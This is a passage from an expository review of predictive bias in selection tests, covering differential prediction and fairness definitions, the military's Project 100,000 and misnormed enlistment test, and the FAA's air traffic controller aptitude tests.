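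In *Differential Prediction Generalization in College Admissions Testing*, Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce used records from up to 176 colleges to compare 29,734 Black students with 304,372 White students, and made a Hispanic-White comparison of similar size. Differential prediction varied between colleges by more than sample size and range restriction could explain, so a college could not assume that the national average applied to its own students.

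*On the Assessment of Predictive Bias in Selection Systems With Multiple Predictors* (2021) found instead that the long-observed racial differences generalize. It analyzed composites of grades and test scores, whereas the earlier work examined each measure separately. A college that adds its measures together has good reason to test the total, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Dahlke (2019) likewise concluded in *On the Quantification and Generalizability of Differential Prediction in Selection Systems* that his analyses refuted Aguinis and colleagues.

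Aguinis and Culpepper then tested a composite themselves. They compared one common line, lines with different intercepts, and lines with different intercepts and slopes, using an index that favors a close fit and fewer terms. The version with different intercepts and slopes fitted best in all 247 comparisons of Black and White students and all 264 of Hispanic and White students. That is surprising, because a comparison could include as few as 15 students from one group. The index also doesn't show the size or direction of a difference, so the lines could still be close together at the scores where colleges make decisions.

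### What the equation leaves out

Regression lines can also differ between groups when the groups differ in something that affects performance but isn't in the equation. Suppose that college grades depend on test scores and on how regularly students do their coursework, with a weight of .30 on each, and that the two are unrelated. If women average .30 standard deviations higher in regularity, they will earn grades .09 standard deviations higher than men with the same test score. The test underpredicts women's grades because the college measured only one of the two things that affect them. Adding a measure of regular work would remove the difference.

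Many missing variables could help explain differences by race. Aguinis and Culpepper mention opportunity to learn, academic advising, course difficulty and whether a student is the first in the family to attend college.

In *Differential Prediction for Disadvantaged Students and Schools* (2024), Mbekeani and Koretz tested whether differential prediction could be explained by the high schools students attended. They studied 2011 graduates of New York City's public high schools who enrolled at the City University of New York. After accounting for school characteristics, they found no differential prediction by race or ethnicity among students from the same high school. Overprediction was associated with the school's share of Black and Hispanic students, and was larger for predictions based on high school test scores than for those based on college admission test scores.

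In New York, students from schools with many Black and Hispanic students still earned lower first-year grades than their scores predicted, whatever their own race. This suggests that in other studies a student's race may partly stand in for the school they attended. The study covers one city and one public university system, so the pattern may differ where students travel further or colleges are more selective.

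A college that knows the cause still has to decide what to do about it. It could make its predictions more accurate by marking down applicants from these schools, which would penalize them for their schooling. It could also give them more help in their first year, and then the old prediction line might no longer apply.

### When the measure of performance is biased

Cleary's test treats the criterion as correct. If supervisors rate Black workers .20 standard deviations too low, the data will show overprediction of .20 even when the selection score predicts their actual performance equally well. The same applies to grades if instructors mark one group more harshly.

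One way to check is to use objective measures of performance, such as counted output, instead of ratings. *Underprediction of performance for US minorities using cognitive ability measures* did this for 972 workers at a clothing manufacturer. Cognitive ability correlated more strongly with performance for Black employees than for White employees, and a common cut-off would have underpredicted Black applicants' performance. This reverses the usual finding, but it comes from a single company.

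Tests can also understate ability. *Stereotype threat* is the worry that a poor result will confirm a negative belief about one's group. If this worry lowers people's test scores but not their performance at work, the test will underpredict how well they do the job.

A bias in the test and a bias in the performance ratings can mask each other. Suppose two groups are equally capable, but the test underrates one of them by .50 standard deviations and supervisors underrate the same group by .155. With a validity of .31, the gap in test scores predicts a gap in ratings of .31 × .50, or .155, which is exactly the gap in the supervisors' ratings. The two groups' regression lines therefore coincide, and Cleary's test detects no bias.

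The choice of outcome and model can also change whether predictions for a group are too high or too low. College admission tests tend to overpredict Black and Hispanic students' first-year grades. AERA's *Algorithms Used by Universities to Predict Student Success May Be Racially Biased* (2024) reports that predictive algorithms commonly used by colleges underestimate the same groups' likely success.

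### Equal prediction and equal chances for the capable

In the early 1970s, several psychologists proposed other definitions of a fair test. Robert Thorndike argued in 1971 that each group's share of places should match its share of the people who would succeed. Richard Darlington set out several definitions the same year, including one that requires people who perform equally well to have the same average score in every group. In 1973, Nancy Cole proposed that people who would succeed should have the same chance of selection whatever their group.

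These definitions conflict with each other, and with a single cut-off, even when the test has no predictive bias. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply to the navy. Group A averages 100 on the test and group B averages 85, both with a standard deviation of 15. The test has a validity of .50 within each group, and the same line predicts performance for both. The navy considers applicants capable if they would dive at least as well as the average member of group A. By that standard, 500 people in group A and 309 in group B are capable.

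With a cut-off of 100 for everyone, the navy selects 500 people from group A and 159 from group B. An applicant from either group who scores exactly 100 has a 50 percent chance of success. But the navy selects 67 percent of the capable people in group A and only 32 percent of those in group B.

The table keeps the cut-off for group A at 100 and shows what each definition would require for group B.

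| Rule | Cut-off for B | Selected from B | Share of B's capable applicants selected | Chance of success at B's cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same cut-off | 100 | 159 | 32% | 50% |
| Thorndike | 92.5 | 309 | 53% | 39% |
| Darlington | 89 | 401 | 64% | 33% |
| Cole | 88 | 429 | 67% | 32% |

Under Cole's rule, capable applicants have the same chance of being selected in both groups. But the navy accepts people from group B who have a 32 percent chance of success, while rejecting people from group A who score 99 and have a nearly 50 percent chance. More than half of the 429 people it selects from group B fail.

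The conflict arises because the test is imperfect and the groups contain different proportions of capable people. Many capable people score below any cut-off, and a larger share of them do so in the group with the lower average score. A test would satisfy all four rules at once if it were perfect, or if the groups had the same average scores and performance and the test worked equally well in both.

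Changing the scores to close the gap does not avoid the choice. If one line already predicts performance well for both groups, adding points to one group's scores makes the line overpredict that group's performance. Zhang et al. (2023) point out that researchers have rarely studied whether hiring algorithms designed to equalize selection outcomes create this predictive bias.

### Does Cleary's test settle whether a score is fair?

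Supporters of Cleary's test can say that it matches the selector's aim. Schmidt and Hunter argued in 1974 that anyone who accepts selection on individual merit should consider it unfair to overpredict or underpredict the performance of any person or group. On this view, two applicants with the same expected performance deserve the same treatment, and a group's lower average is not evidence against the selection test. The *Standards* and SIOP's *Principles* both define predictive bias in terms of prediction lines, and American courts have adopted the same approach. Cleary's test also gives an employer something definite to check.

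Meade and Tonidandel (2010), in *Not Seeing Clearly With Cleary*, think psychologists rely far too much on comparing groups' regression lines. A difference between the lines doesn't prove that the test is flawed, since it may come from a missing variable or a biased criterion. They add that removing differential prediction may be impossible in some cases and undesirable in others. In the example of women's coursework, an employer could abandon a good test of reasoning because it didn't measure diligence.

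The opposite error is to treat matching regression lines as proof of fairness. Aguinis and colleagues describe bias as a statistical concept and fairness as a social one with at least four definitions. Cleary's test can show whether a score of 110 predicts the same rating in both groups, but not whether the ratings are just or how a navy should weigh a failed recruit against a capable applicant it turned away.

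The Pentagon's advisory committee on military testing endorsed Wise and colleagues' conclusion that the technical composites were fair by their definition of the word. But it also urged the Defense Department to explore changes in training and testing that would open technical jobs to more people, because many women and minority applicants had little experience with the auto repair, electronics and mechanics the tests covered.

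## What happened when the US military admitted recruits below its test standard?

Corrections for range restriction depend on assumptions about how people below the cut-off would have performed. The US military has twice admitted several hundred thousand people who scored below its usual standard, first on purpose and then by mistake. Researchers could compare their records with those of other recruits.

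### The AFQT and its categories

The AFQT score comes from four parts of the ASVAB: arithmetic reasoning, mathematics knowledge, word knowledge and paragraph comprehension. It is a percentile, so a recruit who scores 31 did about as well as the 31st person from the bottom in a reference group of 100. The original reference group was the nearly 11.7 million men, including officers, on duty on December 31, 1944, according to *History of the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery* (Fischl, Hoshaw and colleagues, 1980).

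The Pentagon sorts the test scores into categories and describes how trainable people in each category tend to be and how well they do on the job. *Reassessing Project 100,000* (Warne, 2026) gives the matching IQ ranges.

| Category | Percentile | IQ | Trainability and job performance, as the Pentagon describes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 93–99 | 122 and above | Above average |
| II | 65–92 | 106–121 | Above average |
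| IIIA | 50–64 | 100–105 | Average |
| IIIB | 31–49 | 93–99 | Average |
| IVA | 21–30 | 88–92 | Below average |
| IVB | 16–20 | 85–87 | Below average |
| IVC | 10–15 | 81–84 | Below average |
| V | 1–9 | 80 and below | Markedly below average |

The services do not normally accept anyone in Category V. The number of people they accept from Category IV has changed with the demand for soldiers.

### Project 100,000

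In August 1966 Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, announced that the military would accept men its tests had kept out. He believed the tests underrated men from poor families and that good training would equip them for civilian work. Project 100,000 ran from October 1966 to December 1971. Warne counts 341,127 men, 91 percent of whom entered under lower test standards and the rest under lower medical standards. Bateman, in *Project 100,000*, puts the total at about 346,000 and describes the change as a cut in the minimum score from 31 to 10. Before the project, some men in Category IV could already enlist if they had a high school diploma or did well enough on other tests.

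The typical man in the program had an IQ of 83 and read at a sixth-grade level. The table compares men in the program with other servicemen over roughly their first two years.

| Outcome | Project 100,000 | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Passed basic training | 94.6% | 97.5% |
| Repeated part of basic training | 5.9% | 1.7% |
| Passed training for their assigned job | 90% | 96% |
| Received minor punishment without a trial | 13.4% | 8.2% |
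| Faced a court-martial | 3.0% | 1.4% |
| Reached pay grade E-4 or higher | 66.7% | 81.6% |

The men of Project 100,000 failed basic training about twice as often as men in the comparison group, but few of them failed. If the military had turned away 1,000 of them, it would have avoided 54 failures and lost 946 men who passed. If it had replaced them with men like those in the comparison group, it would still have had 25 failures.

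These figures allow a rough check on whether performance collapses below a cut-off. Army recruits averaged an IQ of about 100 in 1967, so the program's men scored roughly 17 points, or 1.1 standard deviations, lower. If performance in basic training follows a bell curve, the two pass rates put the groups about .35 standard deviations apart in performance. Performance fell by about .31 standard deviations for each standard deviation of ability, which is close to what the middle estimate of validity would predict. This calculation applies the Army's average to men from all four services and ignores the extra chances given to weak trainees. Still, the basic training figures show a gradual decline with no sudden drop.

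Failure rates also depended on how badly the military needed men. Between July 1969 and June 1970, as the war wound down, failures in basic training rose to 12.4 percent for the program's men and 4.4 percent for the others. Officers who had to reduce numbers often discharged men in Category IV first.

Promotion rates varied even more between services. After 19 to 24 months, 86 percent of the program's men in the Army had reached E-4 or higher, compared with 94 percent of other soldiers. In the Navy, the figures were 13 and 70 percent. Almost no sailor in Category IV qualified for a job that required classroom training, so the Navy's figures partly reflect the jobs it gave these men.

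### Training for harder work

The military mostly gave the program's men simple jobs, such as cook, supply clerk or infantryman, so their pass rates are weak evidence of how they would do in skilled work. The Navy tried training 30 men with IQs between 85 and 90 for a harder job, repairing airframes, the structural parts of aircraft. It sent them through three courses and gave them extra help. The instructors hoped the men would do well in the last course, which was practical.

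A third of the men had to repeat the first course, and more than 85 percent had to repeat each of the other two. Six of the 30 still failed the last course, a rate of 20 percent, compared with the usual 1.2 percent among trainees with an average IQ of about 110. By the same rough calculation as before, performance fell by almost one standard deviation for each standard deviation drop in ability, about three times as steeply as in basic training. Thirty men are too few for a precise figure, but a straight-line projection from basic training would have badly underestimated their difficulties.

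The 30 men averaged more than two standard deviations below the usual trainees on some tests of job knowledge. The gap was smaller and not statistically significant in practical work such as metalworking. After seven months on the job, their supervisors rated them .80 standard deviations lower than their colleagues, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = .052).

Low scorers could often learn a task if given enough time. For *Aptitude Level and the Acquisition of Skills and Knowledges* (1969), Fox, Taylor and Caylor taught 183 Army recruits eight tasks, including assembling a rifle, preparing a missile and plotting positions on a combat board. Each recruit had his own instructor, who answered questions and corrected mistakes immediately. Depending on the task, low scorers needed two to four times as much training as high scorers, and two to six times as much prompting. They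 eventually reached the same level as high scorers on some tasks but not on others.

Fox and colleagues also found that middle scorers learned more like high scorers than like low ones. A given difference in score may therefore matter more near the bottom of the scale, depending on how far apart the three groups' scores were. The low scorers varied widely, and on every task a few of them learned as fast as men in the higher groups.

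### Four Army jobs, and the effect of experience

Warne considers an Army study of four jobs the best evidence on how low scorers performed after training. Its researchers, led by Robert Vineberg and Elaine Taylor, studied armor crewmen, repairmen, supply specialists and cooks. They measured performance using supervisors' ratings, a written test of job knowledge, and job tasks that examiners scored by fixed rules.

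Men in Categories I to III did better on job tasks than men in Category IV in all four jobs just after training. Category IV armor crewmen and cooks caught up after five years or more, but Category IV repairmen and supply specialists never did. The gap in job knowledge did not close in any of the four jobs, which could matter in situations that routine doesn't cover.

Most men in every category got satisfactory ratings from their supervisors, which fits the earlier finding that ability predicts hands-on performance better than it predicts ratings. From these ratings alone, the Army could have concluded that the test standard made little difference.

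The study compared men with different amounts of experience at one point in time rather than following the same men over time. If the weakest low scorers had left, those who stayed would seem to have caught up, though Vineberg and Taylor thought this explanation unlikely. In any case, few of the program's men stayed long enough to benefit. The military expected them to serve 18 to 24 months, and only 32 percent of those in the Army qualified to reenlist.

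Later evidence suggests that low scorers do not usually catch up. In *The Validity of General Cognitive Ability Predicting Job-Specific Performance Is Stable*, Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald (2024) reanalyzed military data on 10,088 people in 31 jobs and found that the interaction between AFQT score and time in service was close to zero on average. Each extra year of service was associated with about the same improvement for low scorers as for high scorers, so the gap between them stayed about as wide.

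The two studies do not necessarily conflict. In the older study, the gap closed in only two jobs, and only after many years. Narrowing in a few jobs might not show up in an average over 31. A service that admits low scorers hoping experience will close the gap would need evidence that it does so in the particular job.

### Did they die at three times the normal rate?

According to a widely repeated claim, the men of Project 100,000 died at three times the rate of other servicemen. Hamilton Gregory, a veteran who met some of these men during his training, reported in a 2015 book that 5,478 of them died in service, which would be 1.6 percent. Warne traced this number to an unnamed "former insider" in the 1970s and could not verify it. When he asked for the records, the Defense Department's data center said it had no individual casualty data for people who served before 1980.

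Other sources give very different figures. According to one unpublished report, 0.4 percent of the program's men who entered in 1969 had died by the end of 1970. At that rate, about 1,365 men would have died across the whole program. Warne thinks this is too low because the same report gave a rate of 0.6 percent for Marines, while a separate study of Marines found a rate several times higher.

That study, by John Plag and colleagues in 1970, is the only one of these sources with a proper comparison group. Among the program's Marines who joined for two years between October 1967 and February 1968, 4.82 percent died, compared with 4.17 percent of other Marines who joined in March 1968. The difference is not statistically significant (p = .207).

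This nonsignificant difference is hard to reconcile with a tripling, though it does not prove that the rates were equal. If the test was two-sided, the p-value implies that the true rate for the program's Marines was probably between 0.4 percentage points below and 1.7 points above the other Marines' rate. A tripled rate would be 12.5 percent, about 8 points above the other Marines' rate.

But the Marine Corps took only a tenth of the program's men. The Army took 70 percent and gave about a third of them combat-related jobs. Low scorers qualified for the infantry more easily than for most other work. The program could therefore have had a higher death rate than the military as a whole even if its men were no more likely to die than others in the same job. Nobody has the records to test this for the Army, and Warne concludes that the question is unresolved.

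### How far the comparisons can be trusted

Several features of Project 100,000 probably made low scorers look better than they would in an ordinary selection program. The military gave them easier jobs and let them repeat courses. Some were also more able than their scores indicated. Fischl and colleagues note that during drafts, many men tried to score badly so that the military would reject them. There were also claims that Navy and Air Force recruiters, who had quotas of low scorers to fill, coached bright men to do badly. Such men would have raised the low scorers' average performance.

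Janice Laurence and Peter Ramsberger, who wrote a critical history of the program in 1991, suspected that the Pentagon monitored it mainly to prove McNamara right. Pressure to do so could have raised ratings and pass rates. But McNamara ordered that supervisors not be told which men were in the program, and many of the official studies were unflattering.

The program's men were also poorer than most recruits and less likely to have finished high school, so some of the difference in discipline may come from their backgrounds rather than whatever the test measures. Because nobody assigned men to the program at random, the comparisons cannot separate these causes.

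### Critics and defenders

Critics of the program stress what it did to individuals. *McNamara's Folly*, a sympathetic review of Gregory's book, retells his stories of a soldier who forgot to board the helicopters after searching a village, and of a guard who shot his own commander because he forgot to ask for the password. But it also says the men's casualties were possibly no worse than those of draftees in general.

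The stories describe rare and deadly mistakes that the program's studies did not count, but the stories cannot show how common such mistakes were. Commanders did not know who belonged to the program, so they may have blamed it for any slow soldier and overlooked its capable ones. Gregory also gave the lowest IQ in Category IV as 71 instead of 81, which makes the program's men sound less able than most of them were.

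Defenders such as Thomas Sticht, who studied the program for many years, point to the large majority who completed their service. In 1983, 8,262 of the men were still serving, and almost a fifth had reached the senior grades E-7 or E-8. Warne, who takes a middle position, thinks the program met a need for manpower and led the services to write clearer training materials, but disproved McNamara's belief that better teaching would make up for low scores. McNamara had also hoped that the men would do better in later life, but in a follow-up in 1986 and 1987, those with full-time jobs earned 28 percent less per hour than comparable men who had never served.

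Much of this disagreement is about how to describe the same numbers. A court-martial rate of 3 percent is twice the normal rate, but 97 percent of the men were never court-martialed. Which description matters more depends on how much harm a failure would do, which is different for a cook than for a guard with a loaded rifle.

### The misnormed test

In January 1976 all the services began using one new test battery for enlistment, and its table for converting the number of right answers into a percentile, a step called *norming*, was wrong. According to Fischl and colleagues, test developers had linked earlier versions of the AFQT to a test from the Second World War, but they linked the new version to scores from the services' own separate tests.

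*Performance of Navy Service Members Erroneously Enlisted* (Boyer, 1981) compares the old percentiles with the corrected ones. A recruit with a raw score of 39 was recorded at the 49th percentile, almost exactly average, but belonged at the 31st. A recruit with a raw score of 31 was recorded at the 30th percentile instead of the 17th.

Drill instructors noticed a problem with new Marine recruits before statisticians did. *Solving a Marine Corps Recruiting Mystery*, an account by CNA, the research center that found the scoring error, describes how the general in charge of Marine recruit training went to CNA analyst Bill Sims in the mid-1970s. The test results were the best ever, but the instructors thought the new recruits were slow. Sims found that low scorers' percentiles were 15 to 17 points too high and that some recruiters were coaching applicants. The Pentagon doubted him until further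 studies confirmed the error, and the services did not have a corrected test until 1980.

CNA says about 360,000 recruits should have been ineligible. Warne cites a count of 423,590 people in Categories IV and V whom the services admitted by mistake. Both figures are larger than the number of recruits admitted under Project 100,000.

An ordinary validity study would probably have missed the problem. The Navy had asked for time to do such a study before the test came into use, checking it against results in its training schools. A wrong conversion table leaves people in the same order, so scores would have correlated with performance about as well as with a correct table. The error mattered because the services applied a fixed cut-off to the wrong percentiles.

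The mistake had two advantages over Project 100,000 for research. There was no draft, so applicants had no reason to fail on purpose. Nobody knew who the low scorers were, so supervisors could neither favor them nor hold their scores against them.

Boyer, a Navy officer, followed 12,781 men who joined the Navy in the summer of 1977. By the correct norms, 1,581 of them were ineligible. He checked whether each man was still serving after about 33 months and whether he had completed an "A-School", which teaches the skills for a particular Navy job.

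| Group | Still serving | Completed A-School |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible, high school graduates | 79% | 57% |
| Ineligible, high school graduates | 75% | 19% |
| Eligible, no diploma | 55% | 29% |
| Ineligible, no diploma | 51% | 14% |

Whether a man stayed in the Navy depended far more on his diploma than on his test score. Graduates who scored below the standard stayed much more often than eligible men without diplomas. If the Navy's main concern was people leaving early, school records would have been more useful than the AFQT.

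Technical training shows the opposite pattern. Eligible men completed A-School two to three times as often as ineligible men with the same level of education. But the comparison includes men the Navy never sent to A-School, and the Navy used the same test battery to assign jobs, so some of the difference comes from who was sent.

Only 89 of the 1,581 ineligible men met all three of Boyer's measures of success: staying in, finishing A-School and reaching E-4. A surprising number of them, 26, were in Category V, which had only 87 men. Boyer suggested that the group was too small to give a reliable result, but faulty records are a likelier explanation. His conversion table also puts raw scores that low in Category V under the old norms, yet the Navy had recorded only 13 men in that category when they enlisted. Most of the 87 probably had better scores than the data file showed.

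Boyer cites an estimate that a quarter of the Army's recruits from 1976 to 1980 would have been ineligible under correct norms. Warne thinks that performance noticeably deteriorated in these years but not during Project 100,000, when the Army's average IQ fell by only a point in the first full year. The discovery of the norming error led the military to study much more closely how test scores relate to job performance, including in Project A.

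### The preparatory courses

The Army and Navy now admit some low scorers on the condition that they first raise their scores. The Congressional Research Service's *Future Servicemember Preparatory Courses* (2026) describes both programs, which have academic tracks and separate tracks for people with too much body fat. The Army's academic track began in 2022 and takes recruits who score from 21 to 30. They study English and mathematics in three-week blocks for up to 90 days, and move on to basic training once they score at least 31. The Navy's began in 2024 and takes recruits from all of Category IV.

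Army officials told a reporter that 15.3 percent of soldiers from the preparatory course's academic track dropped out of basic training, compared with 11.3 percent of soldiers who didn't take the course. Within two years of enlistment, 25 percent of graduates from either track had left the Army, compared with 20 percent of other recruits.

The Navy lost about 11 percent of both academic-track graduates and regular recruits during basic training and the six months after it. Only 0.7 percent of the graduates failed basic training, compared with 10 percent of regular recruits, but 10.6 percent of the graduates left in the next six months, compared with 0.6 percent of the others. The graduates had also been through an extra screening, because only about half of the academic track's students went on to basic training in one four-month period in 2024.

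A higher score after the course may not mean a recruit has become more able. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Army's Future Soldier Preparatory Course* (2025) found that the Army let trainees retest after as little as seven days, although its own rules required six months. Until February 2024 the Army used only one version of the test, and drill sergeants who ran study sessions also supervised the exam.

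Some recruits would reach the minimum score just by retaking the test. If the test has a reliability of .90, a recruit whose true level is the 25th percentile has about a 29 percent chance of reaching the 31st on any one attempt. Over three attempts, the number the Army allows, his chance is about 64 percent, even if he learns nothing between them.

Some low scores may also have understated the recruits' ability. The inspectors met many trainees who struggled to speak or understand English, and a test of vocabulary and reading is a poor measure of their reasoning. A few weeks of English lessons could raise both their scores and their performance.

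The services then used the new scores to report the quality of their recruits. By March 2025, 11.3 percent of the Navy's recruits for that fiscal year had enlisted with scores in Category IV, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *The DoD's Calculation and Reporting of Future Servicemember Preparatory Course Graduates* (2025). The Navy reported 7.2 percent because it left out recruits who had since improved their scores. The inspectors considered this unlawful, but Pentagon officials disagreed. In December 2025, Congress changed the law to let the services leave out graduates who reach Category III within the same fiscal year.

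The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Navy's Future Sailor Preparatory Course* (2025) called the program effective because 4,865 recruits had completed the academic track and another 1,137 the fitness track. These figures measure entry to the Navy, not work at sea. The Congressional Research Service found no study of how graduates of the Navy or Army course perform in their jobs. The Army is tracking how many of its graduates leave during their first term.

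## Do scores predict who performs safely in aviation and medicine?

The military's records mostly show who finished training and who stayed in the service. For air traffic controllers, pilots and doctors, it matters more whether other people come to harm. Few studies measure this directly, and most aviation research also measures success in training.

### The AT-SAT test for air traffic controllers

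The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs civilian air traffic control in the United States, used to put recruits through a nine-week screening course. *The Utility of the Air Traffic Selection and Training Test Battery* (Pierce, Bleckley and Crayton, 2013) reports that 43 percent of recruits failed or withdrew between 1985 and 1992. In 2002 the FAA began using a computerized aptitude test, AT-SAT, so that its academy could concentrate on training.

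*The Validity of the Air Traffic Selection and Training (AT-SAT) Test Battery* (Broach, Byrne and colleagues, 2013) describes the test's eight parts. Applicants read clusters of dials, solved problems about speed and distance, judged angles, completed analogies and watched a display for changing targets. They also managed a simulated production line, directed aircraft on a simplified radar screen and answered questions about their experiences and habits. The FAA combined the weighted parts into a score out of 100. Applicants needed 70 to pass. The FAA classed those who scored 85 or more as "Well Qualified" and considered them first.

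Three studies compared AT-SAT scores with later or current performance.

| Study | People | Outcome | Observed correlation | Corrected for range restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001, concurrent | About 1,000 controllers at centers that handle high-altitude traffic | Ratings by peers and supervisors, plus a computerized performance test | .52 | .68 |
| 2012, concurrent | 302 airport tower controllers | The same kinds of measures | .42 | Not corrected |
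| 2013, predictive | 1,950 new controllers | Full certification at the first facility | .127 | .188 |

A fully certified controller can work every position at a facility without supervision. Of the 1,950 recruits in the last study, 80 percent reached that level and the rest failed or moved to an easier facility.

### Why the later correlation was so low

Chance can't explain the difference, since the 95 percent confidence interval for the later correlation is only about .08 to .17. Two of the likely causes are statistical. First, scores varied less among the recruits than among applicants, with standard deviations of 6.3 and 9.4 points (a ratio, U, of 1.5). Second, the later study recorded only success or failure, while the earlier ones graded performance on a scale.

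If the correlation with graded performance were .52 among all applicants, direct selection with a U of 1.5 would lower it to .38, and recording performance as pass or fail would lower it further to about .26. The observed correlation was .127, about half of that, so something else must also have lowered it.

Some features of the concurrent studies may have inflated their correlations. Years of practice can improve both a controller's work and their performance on a simplified radar exercise. Part of the performance measure was a computerized test, which may have rewarded some of the same skills as AT-SAT. The .42 comes from the subtest weighting that best fitted the data, so the correlation is likely to be somewhat lower in a new sample.

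After the first study, the FAA also reweighted the subtests to narrow score gaps, because Black and Hispanic controllers had scored lower than White controllers, and women lower than men. Its researchers expected about 67 percent of applicants to pass the new version, but more than 90 percent did. Broach and colleagues add that the original weights were meant to find people who would perform better than average, not to predict who would certify.

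Prediction was harder in the later study. On average, 34 months passed between the test and the end of training, and some recruits may have left because of housing costs, long commutes or childcare. The data also left out everyone who failed at the academy. Standards differed greatly between facilities. In Pierce and colleagues' data on recruits from the general public, 17.5 percent of those assigned to small airport facilities were unsuccessful, compared with 29.8 percent at large ones. The FAA assigned people according to its needs and their preferences, so a high scorer could fail at a busy airport while a low scorer succeeded at a quiet one.

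### What a weak correlation was worth to the FAA

Broach and colleagues conclude that AT-SAT was a valid predictor. Among recruits rated Well Qualified, 82 percent certified at their first facility, compared with 71 percent of those who scored from 70 to 84.99. Broach and colleagues describe the first group as 1.86 times more likely to certify, but 1.86 is the ratio of the odds, and the first group's probability of certifying was 1.16 times the second's.

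The scores predicted individual outcomes poorly. The researchers used them to flag 873 recruits as likely failures, but 656 of those recruits went on to certify. The flags missed 173 of the 390 recruits who didn't certify.

They estimate that hiring only Well Qualified recruits would have avoided 77 failures and saved about $7 million, at $93,000 for each year of training. It would also have excluded 184 people who certified. If the FAA had filled all 261 places with more Well Qualified recruits, about 48 of those would have failed at the usual rate, so the net reduction would have been about 29 failures, saving about $2.7 million. That could still justify the test, which cost about $360 per applicant, because avoiding one failure after a year of training would pay for about 258 tests.

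In 2014 the FAA began requiring applicants to pass a 62-question questionnaire about their backgrounds before they could take AT-SAT. Rejected applicants alleged in court that it awarded 15 points for having had one's lowest high school grade in science, 2 for holding a pilot's certificate and none for a control tower rating, according to AVweb's *FAA Reaches $68.8 Million Settlement in DEI-Related Hiring Lawsuit*. One of them, Andrew Brigida, had a perfect AT-SAT score. He and others sued for racial discrimination, which the FAA denied. The two sides told the court in late 2026 that they had reached a settlement, which still needs the court's approval.

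Empirically keyed biodata questionnaires award points for whatever answers went with good performance in the past, so one with a strange-looking scoring key can still be valid. But such a questionnaire is vulnerable once applicants learn the key. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Asked Whether the Air Traffic Controller Test Works* (2026) cites a court opinion that reports an FAA official's sworn statement that applicants had pooled their answers to work out the scoring. Fewer than 10 percent of the 28,000 people who took the questionnaire in 2015 passed, so it affected selection far more than the aptitude test that followed it. The FAA had dropped the questionnaire by 2018.

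Government lawyers defended the change partly by arguing that AT-SAT was ineffective because more than 95 percent of applicants passed. The pass mark did exclude very few people, but only 59 percent of applicants in Pierce and colleagues' sample reached the Well Qualified band, and the FAA hired mostly from that band.

### ATSA and the evidence for it

The FAA replaced AT-SAT in November 2016 with the Air Traffic Skills Assessment (ATSA). By then AT-SAT's questions and answers had leaked, according to the National Academies' *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (2025). To develop the new test, the FAA's consultants measured 15 abilities and traits in 1,380 controllers and compared the results with supervisors' assessments. They also tested 620 academy students and compared their scores with their final exam results. The FAA kept seven of the 15 for the new test. The National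 Academies' account gives no correlations for either comparison.

NATCA's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2017), which the controllers' union and the FAA signed in December 2015, set the terms for this research. The FAA drew a random list of controllers and students, but taking part was voluntary, so the volunteers may have differed from those who declined. Managers wrote performance reviews solely for the research, which gave them less reason to be lenient.

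In January 2023 the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA had taken steps to validate the design of its controller selection test, the ATSA, but had no plan to check whether the people selected with it became successful controllers. Few outcomes were available by then, since 126 of the roughly 1,000 people who had taken the ATSA and graduated from the academy since fiscal 2018 had certified as controllers. The FAA promised to finish acting on the inspector general's recommendation by October 2023.

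The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had still not compared scores with certification when the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, published *Air Traffic Control Workforce* (2025). Officials explained that the FAA kept its records in three databases with no common identifier, so GAO matched the records itself for people who applied from 2017 to 2022 and received a tentative job offer. The last column below is calculated from GAO's counts.

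| ATSA score | Offers | Began the academy | Certified or still in training, as a share of offers | Certified or still in training, as a share of those who began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70–79.9 | 238 | 19% | 8% | 39% |
| 80–84.9 | 1,555 | 20% | 9% | 45% |
| 85–89.9 | 2,873 | 45% | 26% | 56% |
| 90–94.9 | 2,223 | 52% | 29% | 56% |
| 95–99.9 | 1,204 | 52% | 32% | 61% |
| 100 | 998 | 52% | 33% | 64% |

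GAO highlights that 29 percent of people who scored above 85 had certified or were still in training, compared with 9 percent of those who scored from 80 to 84.9. Most of this difference arose before training began, so it supports the test less than it appears to. Half of the higher group started at the academy, compared with a fifth of the lower group, and most of those who never started dropped out during medical and security checks. An aptitude test is unlikely to predict medical clearance that well. The FAA may instead have processed high scorers first.

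Among people who began training, the gap was much smaller, at 58 percent versus 45 percent. If each band is assigned its middle score, the correlation between score and outcome is about .09, slightly lower than AT-SAT's .127. This figure is rough, partly because it counts everyone still in training as a success. GAO also calls its analysis illustrative because some records didn't match and the FAA changed its score thresholds during the period.

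Whether a recruit had attended a college program in air traffic control was about as informative as the score. Among recruits who began at the academy, 65 percent of those who had attended such a program had certified or were still in training, compared with 55 percent of the others.

### Giving the highest scorers priority

In its 2025 hiring round, the FAA said it would give academy places first to the candidates with the highest ATSA scores (Revill, *FAA: 'Supercharged' ATC Hiring Plan Refers 8,000 Candidates*). GAO's figures suggest a modest benefit. If they hold, about 64 percent of an academy class with all perfect scores would succeed, compared with 56 percent of a class with scores from 85 to 89.9.

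The benefit also depends on whether the FAA has enough applicants to turn some away. In fiscal 2024, 2,184 applicants without experience scored 85 or higher, and typically only about half of such applicants clear the medical and security checks. The FAA wanted 1,800 new controllers that year, including experienced ones. When it needs nearly every well-qualified applicant, ranking them by score mostly changes who starts first.

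Hiring has grown since then. AVweb's *FAA Reports Record Controller Trainee Hiring* gives a total of 2,235 trainees for fiscal 2026. But Reuters' *US watchdog to review high failure rate in FAA air traffic control* reports that more than 30 percent of trainees failed in 2024, and that the inspector general also blamed an outdated curriculum and a shortage of instructors. A better test can't fix those problems, and poor training can make a good test look less useful than it is.

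In May 2024, Congress ordered the FAA to review the Air Traffic Skills Assessment (ATSA) within 180 days, and the agency planned to have a new version ready in 2026. At the end of October 2026, Bureaucracy Times found no public sign that the FAA had completed the review. The inspector general had announced another audit of the test two weeks earlier.

### Selecting pilots

The US Air Force ranks would-be pilots with a summary score called the Pilot Candidate Selection Method (PCSM). The score combines the pilot section of the Air Force's written officer test, a computerized test of skills such as tracking a moving target while doing another task, and the hours a candidate has flown.

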